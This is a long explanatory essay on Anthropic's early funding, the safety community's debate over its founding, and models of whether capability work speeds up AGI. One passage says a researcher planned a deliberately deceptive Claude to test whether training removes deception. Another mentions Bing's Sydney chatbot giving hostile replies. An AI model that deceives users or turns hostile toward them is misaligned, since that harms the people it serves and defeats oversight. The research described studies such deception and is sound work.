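Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round on May 28, 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the $124 million round. AI Business named the other investors as Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave of Infotech, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grantmaker close to effective altruism.

Anthropic did not say how much each investor put in. Forbes estimates that Tallinn invested about $60 million over this round and the next, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* reports that Moskovitz invested through Open Philanthropy, while AI Business listed him in his own name, and neither gave a figure. The reported valuation also varies, from $461 million in NDTV Profit to $623 million in CzechCrunch.

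Anthropic had about 40 staff when it raised $580 million in its second round, in April 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried led the round, and Tallinn invested again. Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues, also took part. FTX's stake cost $500 million, according to Fortune, or about 71% of the $704 million raised in the two rounds. Tallinn invested an estimated $60 million, so the two donors together supplied roughly four-fifths of Anthropic's early money.

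FTX collapsed that November. FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, so selling them did not affect who controlled the company. The stake sold for $884 million in 2024, and the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers.

Larger and less sympathetic investors arrived in 2023. According to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, Google invested $300 million, and in May the venture firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round and gained a board seat. By July, Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion in total, while OpenAI had raised more than $11 billion.

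People disagree about how much the allied donors mattered. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table* reports that venture firms passed on Anthropic for years because its structure was odd and it seemed too fixated on safety to be a good investment. But one early backer has since said that the founders could easily have raised the same money from venture firms and did not want the profit motive to play a big part. If Newcomer is right, Anthropic might have grown far more slowly without the community's donors.

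People from safety organisations joined too. Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who had moved to Open Philanthropy, joined the board after Tallinn, who did not take a seat himself, argued for him. Evan Hubinger came from MIRI as a researcher. When Vox visited in 2023, he was planning a version of Claude that would deceive its users, to find out whether standard training could remove the deception. An engineer who joined in 2021 has said he thought Anthropic was an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well. He also wrote down in advance some of the things that would make him quit.

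### What supporters thought they were getting

The fullest account of the case for Anthropic from this period is *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, which a LessWrong user named Miranda posted in early 2023. Miranda was deciding whether to join the company's operations team and had talked to people inside and outside it. Miranda wrote that Anthropic wanted to be one of the "top players", working with models about as advanced as those of OpenAI and DeepMind, and that its leaders believed nobody could solve alignment separately from developing AGI. Anthropic soon made the same argument in *Core views on AI safety* (2023).

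Miranda thought the strategy made sense if seven premises held. Four were about the technology: nobody had an obviously better plan that avoided the largest models, nobody understood deep learning well enough to do without experiments, AGI would probably be an extension of deep learning, and behaviour seen in current models would still matter in much stronger ones. Miranda added that if AGI came from somewhere else, Anthropic's safety research would be less useful, but its contribution to the race would also be less dangerous.

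The fifth premise was that Anthropic might bring AGI forward by months or even years, but could still do good if it brought a solution to alignment forward by more. For example, if its work made AGI arrive one year sooner and the solution two years sooner, alignment research would have gained a year relative to AGI.

The last two premises were about the company's character. The company would have to keep track of what it was speeding up, and give up profit, brilliant recruits or investors' goodwill when necessary. It would also have to be able to abandon the whole approach if a better one appeared or the company drifted from its mission.

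Staff gave Miranda several reasons to believe Anthropic could do this. The founders had led safety and policy work at OpenAI, and few people had left since. The company screened recruits for whether they took AI risk seriously, and had grown slowly enough to keep doing so. Its headcount had doubled three times in two years, while OpenAI's had supposedly once grown eightfold in a year. Employees could question whether to deploy a system or publish a paper, and leaders took their doubts seriously.

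Many supporters also believed that Anthropic would stay slightly behind the leading labs. One LessWrong commenter said an employee had told them that the company wanted to be near the front so that its experiments would be relevant, but not at the very front, where it would speed up the race. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released Claude much earlier but had waited because of safety concerns. People later argued bitterly about whether Anthropic had ever promised to stay behind and whether it had done so.

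Anthropic's governance was the other attraction, although in early 2023 most of it was only a plan. The company was already a public benefit corporation, and in July it showed Vox the design of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust would hold a special class of shares that paid no dividends and couldn't be sold. As Anthropic passed certain dates and fundraising milestones, the trust would gain the right to choose three of the five directors. The trustees would own no equity and would pick their own successors, and Anthropic's executives could not veto their choices.

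### The objections of early 2023

Ben Hoffman had argued in 2017 that OpenAI would make DeepMind less careful by giving it a credible rival, and critics later made much the same argument about Anthropic as a third competitor. In February 2023, an EA Forum user begged the company not to release Claude, and a reader agreed that a release would accelerate an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Tallinn, who had helped fund Anthropic, told Semafor that starting the company was both "proliferation" and a welcome addition to safety.

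Miranda reported two replies. The first was that OpenAI already meant to push its models forward as fast as it could, so one more competitor would not give it more reason to hurry. The second was that Anthropic might take investors and customers who would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. Miranda acknowledged a separate worry, that another impressive lab would attract more investment to the whole field. Both replies are weak here because they concern only OpenAI's behaviour, and Google and companies that had not yet joined the race could respond to Anthropic too.

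Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, thought the case for Anthropic depended on trust in its leaders. In a comment that Matuschak (2023) preserved in *Anthropic*, he summarised the plan as getting a seat at the table through capability research and then being more careful than everybody else there. He did not think the plan was doomed, but he said he was only marginally better at telling the moral character of Anthropic's leaders from that of FTX's. Without trust, he argued, Anthropic was just "adding another player to an AI arms race".

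Other critics doubted the founders' record. A commenter on Miranda's post called it misleading to describe them as people who had led safety work, when Dario Amodei had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. A defender replied that he had led OpenAI's safety team and written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper. Someone then looked up his LinkedIn profile, which listed him as leading the safety team from 2016 to 2018 and then directing OpenAI's research until the end of 2020, including "the effort to build GPT2 and 3".

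The description was true but left out his most recent and most consequential job. One participant thought it fair to treat GPT-3 as a failure of judgement and a bad sign about his commitment to alignment. The company had not hidden this history, and its 2021 funding announcement listed GPT-3 first among the team's earlier research.

Several readers accepted the need for experiments but could not see why Anthropic had to be a "top player". One asked for a list of behaviours that appear only in the largest models and matter enough to justify the risk. The answers were that some of Anthropic's methods seemed to work only on large models, that philanthropy could not pay for those models, and that a major developer would have more influence on policy. Only the first answer is really about research, while the other two are reasons to run a large business and would apply just as well to a company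 that did very little for safety.

Readers also asked what would happen if Anthropic's employees questioned whether it should be advancing capabilities at all. The reply was that objections had sometimes delayed decisions, but it was hard to tell whether they had changed any. Nobody had yet tested how Anthropic would respond to the larger question, and most people who took jobs there had already accepted the strategy. One commenter suggested that an alignment job there might be worth taking even for someone who thought capability work did harm. Another replied with a warning about "safetywashing", in which good alignment research improves a harmful company's reputation and so helps it recruit and raise money.

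Some objections were requests for information. One LessWrong reader asked whether Anthropic would stop competing and assist a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI, as OpenAI had promised in its charter, and was surprised that Anthropic had said less publicly about such questions than OpenAI or DeepMind. Another reader had searched for details of Anthropic's board and found none. In March 2023, under an EA Forum post that called on people to demand answers from the company, a commenter said Anthropic should start by publishing its list of directors, its bylaws and a record of who owned its shares.

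In July, Vox named Anthropic's four directors: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Muehlhauser, and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. It also named the first five trustees, who included Paul Christiano and the interim head of Effective Ventures, a foundation that supports effective-altruist causes. A LessWrong commenter welcomed the trust as a great update. Vox was more guarded and noted that the trustees came disproportionately from one social movement. Anthropic's board and some observers had chosen these trustees, so people who already doubted the company's leaders had limited reason to feel reassured.

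### How broad was the support?

In 2025 a critic of Anthropic wrote that the safety community had responded to its founding with "broad support". That description fits what people did in 2021 and 2022 better than what they wrote. Donors invested, researchers applied for jobs, and community organisations gave the company friendly publicity. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice to effective altruists, released a long interview with Olah in August 2021, and the Future of Life Institute interviewed both Amodeis the following March.

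But few people argued for the company in public. EA Forum's *Anthropic* lists only six posts from 2021 and 2022. Two are about 80,000 Hours interviews, two are questions about the consequences of FTX's collapse, one is a yearly review of alignment research, and one is a set of Clark's opinions on policy. Judging by their titles, none is about whether founding Anthropic was a good idea. The list is incomplete (it omits the March 2023 call for answers), but it suggests that much of the early support was a lack of objections.

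A commenter on the plea not to release Claude thought many newcomers to AI safety felt positively about Anthropic "by default" because of its association with effective altruism. Another reader expected that the company's staff were already thinking about the problem and did not need an anonymous post about it. In the March thread, someone who found it hard to judge whether Anthropic was good or bad for safety was annoyed that effective altruists did not make this uncertainty clearer to newcomers. Miranda's post drew a similar complaint, that it relied on Anthropic's staff and supporters and under-represented critics. Miranda replied that this was deliberate and promised a more critical second part.

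Some people refused to take part. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, declined an opportunity to invest. He later explained that he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become biased in its favour.

Some goodwill toward Anthropic remained at the end of 2023. In October, a post by Christiano about responsible scaling policies, the kind of safety commitment Anthropic had just adopted, received 191 points on the EA Forum. A post the next day that called such policies "risk management done wrong" received 42. The gap is only weak evidence of how the community viewed Anthropic, because readers also upvote posts for being well argued, and Christiano was much better known than the critic.

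By then even Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round, had mixed feelings. In the spring of 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, and he was disappointed that Anthropic did not sign. Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic was "way more safety conscious" than any other lab he had seen, but he was not sure that it, or anyone, should be building such systems.

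## Why might capability work by safety-minded people raise the risk?

Capability work by careful people could raise the risk of catastrophe by bringing AGI closer before anyone knows how to make it safe. Good intentions would not prevent this, because a lab that brings AGI forward by a year takes that year away from every safety researcher in the world. The argument has four premises:

1. Safety research needs serial time, the calendar time that research takes because its steps must follow one another, however many people work on it.
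2. Capability work brings AGI sooner.
3. Other people would not have done all of the same work just as soon.
4. The safety research that capability work makes possible does not make up for the lost time.

Anyone who accepts all four claims should conclude that the work does more harm than good. Most people in these debates agree that capability work brings AGI sooner to some extent, but they disagree about the other claims.

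### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The argument grew out of an idea that Nick Bostrom called differential technological development. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could affect how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, for example, that would mean promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea on the EA Forum, discusses the objection that this is futile because people eventually build whatever is feasible. Even if they do, it may matter a great deal whether the vaccine or the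 weapon comes first.

MichaelA (2021), in *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, distinguished three reasons to want a technology later: it may be better for something else to come first, a gradual change may be easier to cope with than a sudden one, and a distant change may be better than a near one. The case against capability work is mostly about order, because it holds that safety research must finish before AGI arrives.

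Bostrom did not apply his idea to AI in this way in 2002. He favoured getting superintelligence early, because it would help against other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, and people would have to face its own dangers at some point anyway. GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015) put rough numbers on this trade-off, using a survey of people at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risks. The median respondent gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of 19%, with 5 percentage points from AI. GiveWell spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safe AI would end those other risks. On these assumptions, getting AI a year sooner would remove about 0.16 percentage points of other risk.

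Speeding up AI by a year would therefore lower the total risk unless it raised the AI risk by more than 0.16 points, or about 3.3% of its starting value. If 20 more years of research would halve the AI risk, each lost year would add only 0.125 points, so speeding up would slightly lower the total risk. The result reverses for people who worry mostly about AI. If the AI risk is ten times all the others combined, speeding up by a year lowers the total risk only if it raises the AI risk by less than 0.12% of its value. The essayist Brian Tomasik commented that his own ratio was close to ten. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone by default, would presumably put it higher. GiveWell had little confidence in the survey's figures and found no simple way to estimate how much risk a year of speed-up adds, which is what the timeline argument is about.

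### Does safety research need calendar time?

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI argued that alignment research needs serial time, which adding researchers cannot shorten. He imagined that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can split 900 of these into five-year chunks, but the other 100 form four chunks that take 25 years each. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers can finish the 25-year chunks with a year to spare. If capability work brings AGI forward by two years, those chunks will be unfinished when it arrives, even if the capability work enabled researchers to complete all of the other 900 person-years.

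Soares thought that many people could study how current systems behave at once, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds was slow. In the worst case, it might need a new generation of researchers who had grown up with a half-finished theory. He saw that pattern in the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics. Yudkowsky, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), pointed out that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its capabilities at the time. He also thought people were taking the problem far less seriously than they needed to, and that six months would not be enough to change that.

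A LessWrong reader objected that Soares had taken all his examples from theory, where an unusual amount of the work has to be done in sequence. Engineering, the reader argued, goes faster with more people, as it does in wartime. A defender of Soares replied that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew what solving it would involve even in principle. Another reader thought practical skill might be enough, through what they called "alignment escape velocity". If researchers can keep today's systems safe, they can use those systems to help make the next ones safe, and so on, as long as their safety methods stay ahead of the systems' capabilities.

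A third objection was that some slow work may need strong models. One reader gave the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems. Researchers cannot interpret the features that a very small image-recognition network learns, but they can interpret most of those in a larger one. If interpretability research has steps that must be done in order, and some of them need better models, capability work could speed up the slow research as well as the fast.

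Outside the AI-safety community, Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives some support to the general point. Economists' usual models assume that enough research effort can advance technology at any speed, which Epoch AI finds implausible. But limits on parallelization would also apply to capability research, so they could slow the arrival of AGI too. It is reasonable to believe that some safety work takes years no matter who pays for it, but Soares's 25 years are only an illustration, and the share of the work that is serial is unknown.

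### An example in years

One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, identified only as Expert 3, gave a simpler example. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and that someone will use AGI to destroy everything 5 years after it is invented. Anyone who waits for AGI before starting will be only halfway to a solution by then.

If progress adds up evenly, each year before AGI solves a twentieth of the problem and each year afterwards solves a tenth. If AGI arrives in T years, the work finishes exactly on time when

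T/20 + 5/10 = 1

Researchers can solve half of the problem in the five years after AGI. They have to solve the other half before it arrives, so AGI must be at least T = 10 years away. If it arrives in 8 years instead, they will have solved only 90% of the problem (8/20 + 5/10 = 0.9) when time runs out.

The ten-year requirement depends heavily on what happens after AGI. If humanity has 2 years after AGI instead of 5, AGI must be at least 16 years away. But if having an AGI to study would reduce the whole job to 5 years, researchers could do all of it after AGI arrived. People who expect AGI to transform safety research and people who expect it to leave almost no time for it can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same equation.

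### Direct and indirect speed-up

Capability work directly speeds up progress toward AGI when it removes a technical obstacle. Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours collection thought the most important work of this kind made it more efficient to train large models that understand the world, for instance through better architectures or hardware. The expert thought most academic machine-learning research didn't focus on this, and told students not to worry about their projects.

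Capability work can speed up AI development indirectly when it leads other people to invest more, train larger models or enter the field. Expert 5 objected to exciting demonstrations, and to anything that made AI companies look so profitable that everyone else should start one. Expert 1 thought junior capability jobs were often worth taking for the skills, but made an exception for work that involved raising money or creating hype for a lab whose values the worker did not share. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also worried about applications, because a promising application brings more money to the companies that build the underlying models. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a LessWrong essay, quotes his advice as an example of how far the concern had spread.

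Yudkowsky and Soares have warned against both doing capability work and publishing it. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, wrote up Soares's view that the work was a bad idea for the time being and that publishing it was even more obviously bad. Soares wanted the field to publish almost none of it. Unpublished work would still shorten timelines, because information leaks, but perhaps by much less. He also advised against announcing that something can be done, even without revealing the method. A reader argued that knowing something is possible is often the first step to working out how, and Bensinger agreed that this could speed up rivals a lot.

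Secrecy does little to prevent indirect speed-up, because a company that hides its methods still shows the world what is possible every time it releases a product. Soares credited DeepMind with a different kind of restraint. After about 2016, it had apparently chosen to do less to make AGI seem exciting, which probably weakened its own position somewhat.

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. Someone involved later explained that MIRI feared Soares and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers and then to OpenAI, where it would speed up capability work. The same person came to believe that MIRI had been overcautious and had lacked enough evidence for this fear. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a much broader restriction, a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better AI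 algorithms.

In *Request*, a 2023 post, Soares called pushing the frontier for its own sake "highly anti-social" and asked people to stop. He explained in a reply under the post that he was not asking them to avoid every action with some chance of advancing capabilities. Expert 3 similarly allowed for capability research in strict privacy by a team that could recognise an unsafe system and refrain from using it. But the expert expected that most teams that promised to go private when it mattered would already have published enough for others to follow.

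Publishing some kinds of work may also raise the risk. In his paper on openness, Bostrom thought that being open about goals and safety measures was plausibly good, but that being open about source code, science and possibly capability could make the race so close that no lab could win if it used a safety method that slowed it down.

### Would somebody else have done the work?

A discovery brings AGI forward only by the time it would have taken someone else to make it. If a rival was four months behind, AGI arrives at most about four months sooner, however important the discovery was. Expert 8 in the 80,000 Hours collection used this kind of reasoning to reassure individuals. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had about 6,000 authors in 2021, so one more researcher increases that number by 1/6,000. If AGI were ten years away and progress rose in proportion, that researcher would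 bring it about 15 hours closer.

Expert 9 disagreed, because talent in AI is so concentrated that a few top researchers and engineers account for much of the progress. Expert 8's calculation also does not justify founding a lab, and Expert 8 said it did not apply to significant labs or funders. By the same arithmetic, an organisation that added 5% to the world's effective research effort would make something expected in ten years arrive nearly six months sooner. It might also attract investors and provoke competitors, and counting researchers does not capture those effects.

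According to Bensinger, Soares thought a person or company could lengthen timelines by choosing not to shorten them, without waiting for an agreement or for anyone else to follow. That is true only to the extent that others do not fill the gap. If a company stops and its staff and investors move to a competitor, the world gains very little time.

A comment on *A note about differential technological development* applied Soares's distinction between serial and parallel work to capability research. If building AGI also requires slow steps that must be done in sequence, then only work on those steps brings AGI much closer, and safety-minded people could help with the rest without doing much harm. The commenter suspected Soares would reply that few such steps remained, if any.

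### Can better models repay the lost time?

Many safety researchers defend capability work by arguing that it helps safety research more than it hurts. With the linear model one can calculate how much it has to help. Suppose the work moves AGI from T years away to T − d, and speeds up all safety research before AGI by a fraction g. Researchers then achieve as much before AGI as they would have without it when

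(T − d)(1 + g) = T, so that g = d/(T − d)

If capability work brings AGI forward from ten years away to nine, safety research has to go 1/9 faster, or about 11%, to get the same amount done before AGI. Losing two years requires a 25% speedup, and losing five requires research to double in speed. The required speedup for each lost year is larger when AGI is nearer. Losing one year requires about 5% when AGI is 20 years away, but 50% when it is three years away. Expert 3's figures don't affect the result, because the years after AGI contribute the same amount whether or not the work brings AGI forward.

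If capability work brings AGI forward from ten years away to nine, safety researchers must work 11% faster to make up the lost year, provided the whole field speeds up immediately. If the better models only begin to help after four years, researchers have five years to do six years' work and must work 20% faster. A lab that does a tenth of the world's safety research would have to more than double its own output to raise the total by 11%, unless it let outsiders use its models too.

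The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- It treats all safety research as interchangeable. If Soares is right that better models mostly speed up work that many people can share, then no amount of extra speed there makes up for lost time on the slow theoretical work.
- It assumes steady progress. Safety research might speed up as systems come to resemble AGI, or as AI takes over part of the work, so a year lost now might cost less than a year lost later.
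- It fixes the time available after AGI. In Expert 3's example, a year after AGI is worth two years before it. A lab that brought AGI forward by one year would break even if its caution or influence then gave humanity another six months.
- It counts research and nothing else. Governments may also need time to write laws and negotiate treaties, and other dangers continue while everyone waits.
- It gives no probability of survival. A lost year is fatal if the solution would have been ready just in time, but makes no difference if researchers had years to spare or had no chance anyway.

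A LessWrong reader who wanted Soares to be more quantitative thought the total number of years might be the wrong measure. This reader cared more about the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and having a strong superintelligence. They thought each doubling of that period might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future, and that keeping real systems close to what is technically possible could help lengthen it. Another reader asked why capability work would not bring the end of the period forward as much as the beginning. A third expected the period to be negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood it.

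Bostrom now defends a version of the view that safety research works best late. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) assumes that having a real AGI would bring a "safety windfall". Researchers would make very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for perhaps another year, before the easy discoveries ran out. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach AGI sooner than expected and then delay full deployment, often by a few months or years.

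Bostrom's results count only the interests of people alive today, most of whom will die of age or illness if nothing changes. In a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that this stance was correct. In *Full speed ahead* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström still found the conclusion abhorrent. The plan also depends on somebody being able to pause once AGI exists, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Expert 3 doubted that humanity could coordinate well enough to stop the most overoptimistic developer from going ahead.

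In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers do not think anyone can prevent superintelligence permanently, but they hope the world could be ready by then. A delay that binds every company would avoid the main drawback of safety-minded people withdrawing on their own. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* describes that drawback as handing the labs, and the whole field of AI research, to people who do not take the danger seriously.

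### What one more competitor does to a race

Another lab can increase the risk without bringing AGI any closer, because it may change how careful the others are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this effect in a race where the first AI is powerful enough to decide everything.

In their model, n teams compete. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions when μ is small.

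A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anybody causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing its own level of safety.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating an equally safe rival is worth s × e. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With more teams, each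 is less likely to win at its current level of safety, so it has less to lose by taking a risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. In the first case, weak teams cut corners and strong ones can afford not to. In the second, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead, and it can be completely safe only if the lead is at least as large as e. With μ = 2, the formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

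| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Three teams, e = 1 | Three teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 25% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 53% | 32% |

If enmity stays the same, adding a third team makes the race more dangerous in every row. But a third team can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, for instance, the risk falls from 4.7% to 3.1%, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues still thought dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and recommended encouraging mergers. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that got close to AGI follows similar logic.

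In the table, knowledge also increases the danger, which surprised the researchers. A team that knows a competitor is close behind has a stronger reason to skimp on safety. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, making everyone's capability public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. The LessWrong reader's view that publishing could calm a race, as arms inspections do, depends on information making an agreement possible, which the model leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

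The model does not directly show whether adding a careful competitor raises the risk, because its teams differ only in capability, and a newcomer cuts corners as readily as anyone else once it has a reason to. But suppose a newcomer always took full precautions, and every rival knew it. A more capable leader could then beat it without giving up any safety, so the newcomer would add no pressure as long as it stayed behind. If it got ahead, it might win safely, but its rivals would be tempted to cut their own precautions to overtake it if its lead was smaller than their enmity. This gives some support to people who backed Anthropic in the belief that it would stay slightly behind the leaders, but their case depends on that belief being true and on competitors believing that the company is cautious.

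A newcomer could also do good by increasing trust among the labs. In the table, three teams with half the enmity of two bitter rivals face less risk in two of the three rows and the same risk in the third. Expert 11 in the 80,000 Hours collection thought good faith among the first few labs to build transformative AI was the most important thing people could influence. This expert would accept someone taking a capability job if they could honestly lower, by a single percentage point, one major lab's estimate of the chance that another would betray it. Good faith between Anthropic and OpenAI started out poor, however, because Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly out of distrust of its chief executive.

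One reader of *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, doubted that teams could gain so much by neglecting safety, since an AI may need to be safe in some respects to be of any use. In the model, an extra team affects who builds AGI first and how carefully, but not how soon. The model therefore leaves out the added risk from any technical progress the newcomer makes or investment it attracts to the field. Expert 4 pointed out that AGI arriving early could also reduce the risk, because fewer organisations may be able to build it then.

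## How much have these labs shortened timelines?

OpenAI and Anthropic probably brought the boom in large language models forward, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much sooner AGI will arrive because of them. Written guesses range from a few days to a few years, partly because they are about different things. The guess of a few days is about one researcher's effect on when powerful AI arrives, while the guess of a few years is about OpenAI's effect on when a product like ChatGPT arrived.

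### What would have happened otherwise?

A lab's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe a world without OpenAI or Anthropic, so every estimate depends on a judgement about what other companies would have done instead, and when.

The answer also depends on whether one imagines removing ChatGPT or OpenAI itself. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November 2022, it would still have had GPT-4, which it had finished training that August and released the following March. GPT-4 might then have shocked rivals about three and a half months later than ChatGPT did. If OpenAI had never existed, some other company would have had to decide to spend heavily on language models, and it is much harder to estimate how long that would have taken.

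Even clearly faster product releases may not bring AGI closer. A company that sees a rival catching up can release a model it has already trained, or spend fewer weeks polishing it, without starting on the next one any sooner. If a shortage of chips or electricity later holds every lab back, one that reaches that point early just waits longer. But a speed-up can also grow, because an impressive release attracts money and people that speed up later work.

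### Scaling laws, GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020, Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and other OpenAI researchers, several of whom later founded Anthropic, published a paper on scaling laws for language models. They found that a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training data and the computing power used to train it grow. With enough data and computing power, doubling the model's size cuts the error by about 5%. Labs that read the paper, including OpenAI's rivals, could estimate how well a far bigger model would predict text before paying to train it, which made a large investment easier to defend.

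Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar curves in 2017, so others could evidently find the pattern. But the Baidu paper did not set off a comparable rush, which suggests that acting on the curves mattered more than publishing them.

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. These models showed other labs that making models larger worked, and OpenAI's papers explained how to do it. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for about nine months, but Connor Leahy, an outsider, trained his own version from the published descriptions.

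The evidence about large rivals is mixed. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs who has supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, wrote in 2025 that GPT-3 had caught the attention of researchers elsewhere but not of their executives. By Ellen's account, Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research, failed to persuade the company's leaders to spend much more on language models, and they declared a "code red" only after ChatGPT's release.

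If that is right, GPT-3 did less to start a race than critics sometimes suggest. But that would also weaken the usual reply, that Google would soon have built the same thing anyway because its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017. If Google's leaders did not act even after seeing a working example, they might have taken years to build one without it.

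### Christiano's estimate for human feedback

Critics say that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned raw language models into products customers would pay for, and that the profits funded more capability work. Paul Christiano, one of RLHF's inventors, estimated how much harm his own work on it had done in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023).

He worked on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and said he would "wildly guess" that this work put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

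Christiano argued that RLHF's effect was small because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also said that safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up. Without RLHF, he added, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and then caught up more abruptly when they noticed.

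Oliver Habryka of LessWrong was baffled to read this just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also pointed out that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3, and that giving the public a free, easy-to-use chatbot mattered most.

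Commenters looked for evidence in two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI had trained the earlier one to imitate answers that people rated highly, and the later one with full RLHF. Christiano thought the difference in quality was real but modest, although OpenAI may also have changed the training data. Then Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, whose hostile replies made headlines in February 2023. Habryka believed that Microsoft had used the next-best method after RLHF and ended up with a product it could not sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

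One reader argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work could not have done any good either. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that most work in science and engineering has its effect mainly in this way. He is right, but the same reasoning applies to the harm. If his team developed the method a year early, safety researchers could start studying its flaws that much sooner, but companies could also start selling better products sooner.

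His estimate of a few days is for one person. He had written elsewhere that OpenAI as a whole had meaningfully shortened timelines. One participant in the RLHF debate likewise thought the strongest criticism of safety-minded people was that they had helped train language models at all.

### ChatGPT and the response of rivals

ChatGPT probably sped up AI more by showing other companies how many people wanted such a product than through any new technique. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine, and Google hurried to release one of its own.

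Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, mainly by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano at first found this unreasonable, arguing that if every important event had that much influence, their effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment.

Habryka and Christiano had been counting different things. Habryka put total investment in AI, including what large companies spent internally, at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2–5%. Christiano accepted this and guessed that such an increase would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

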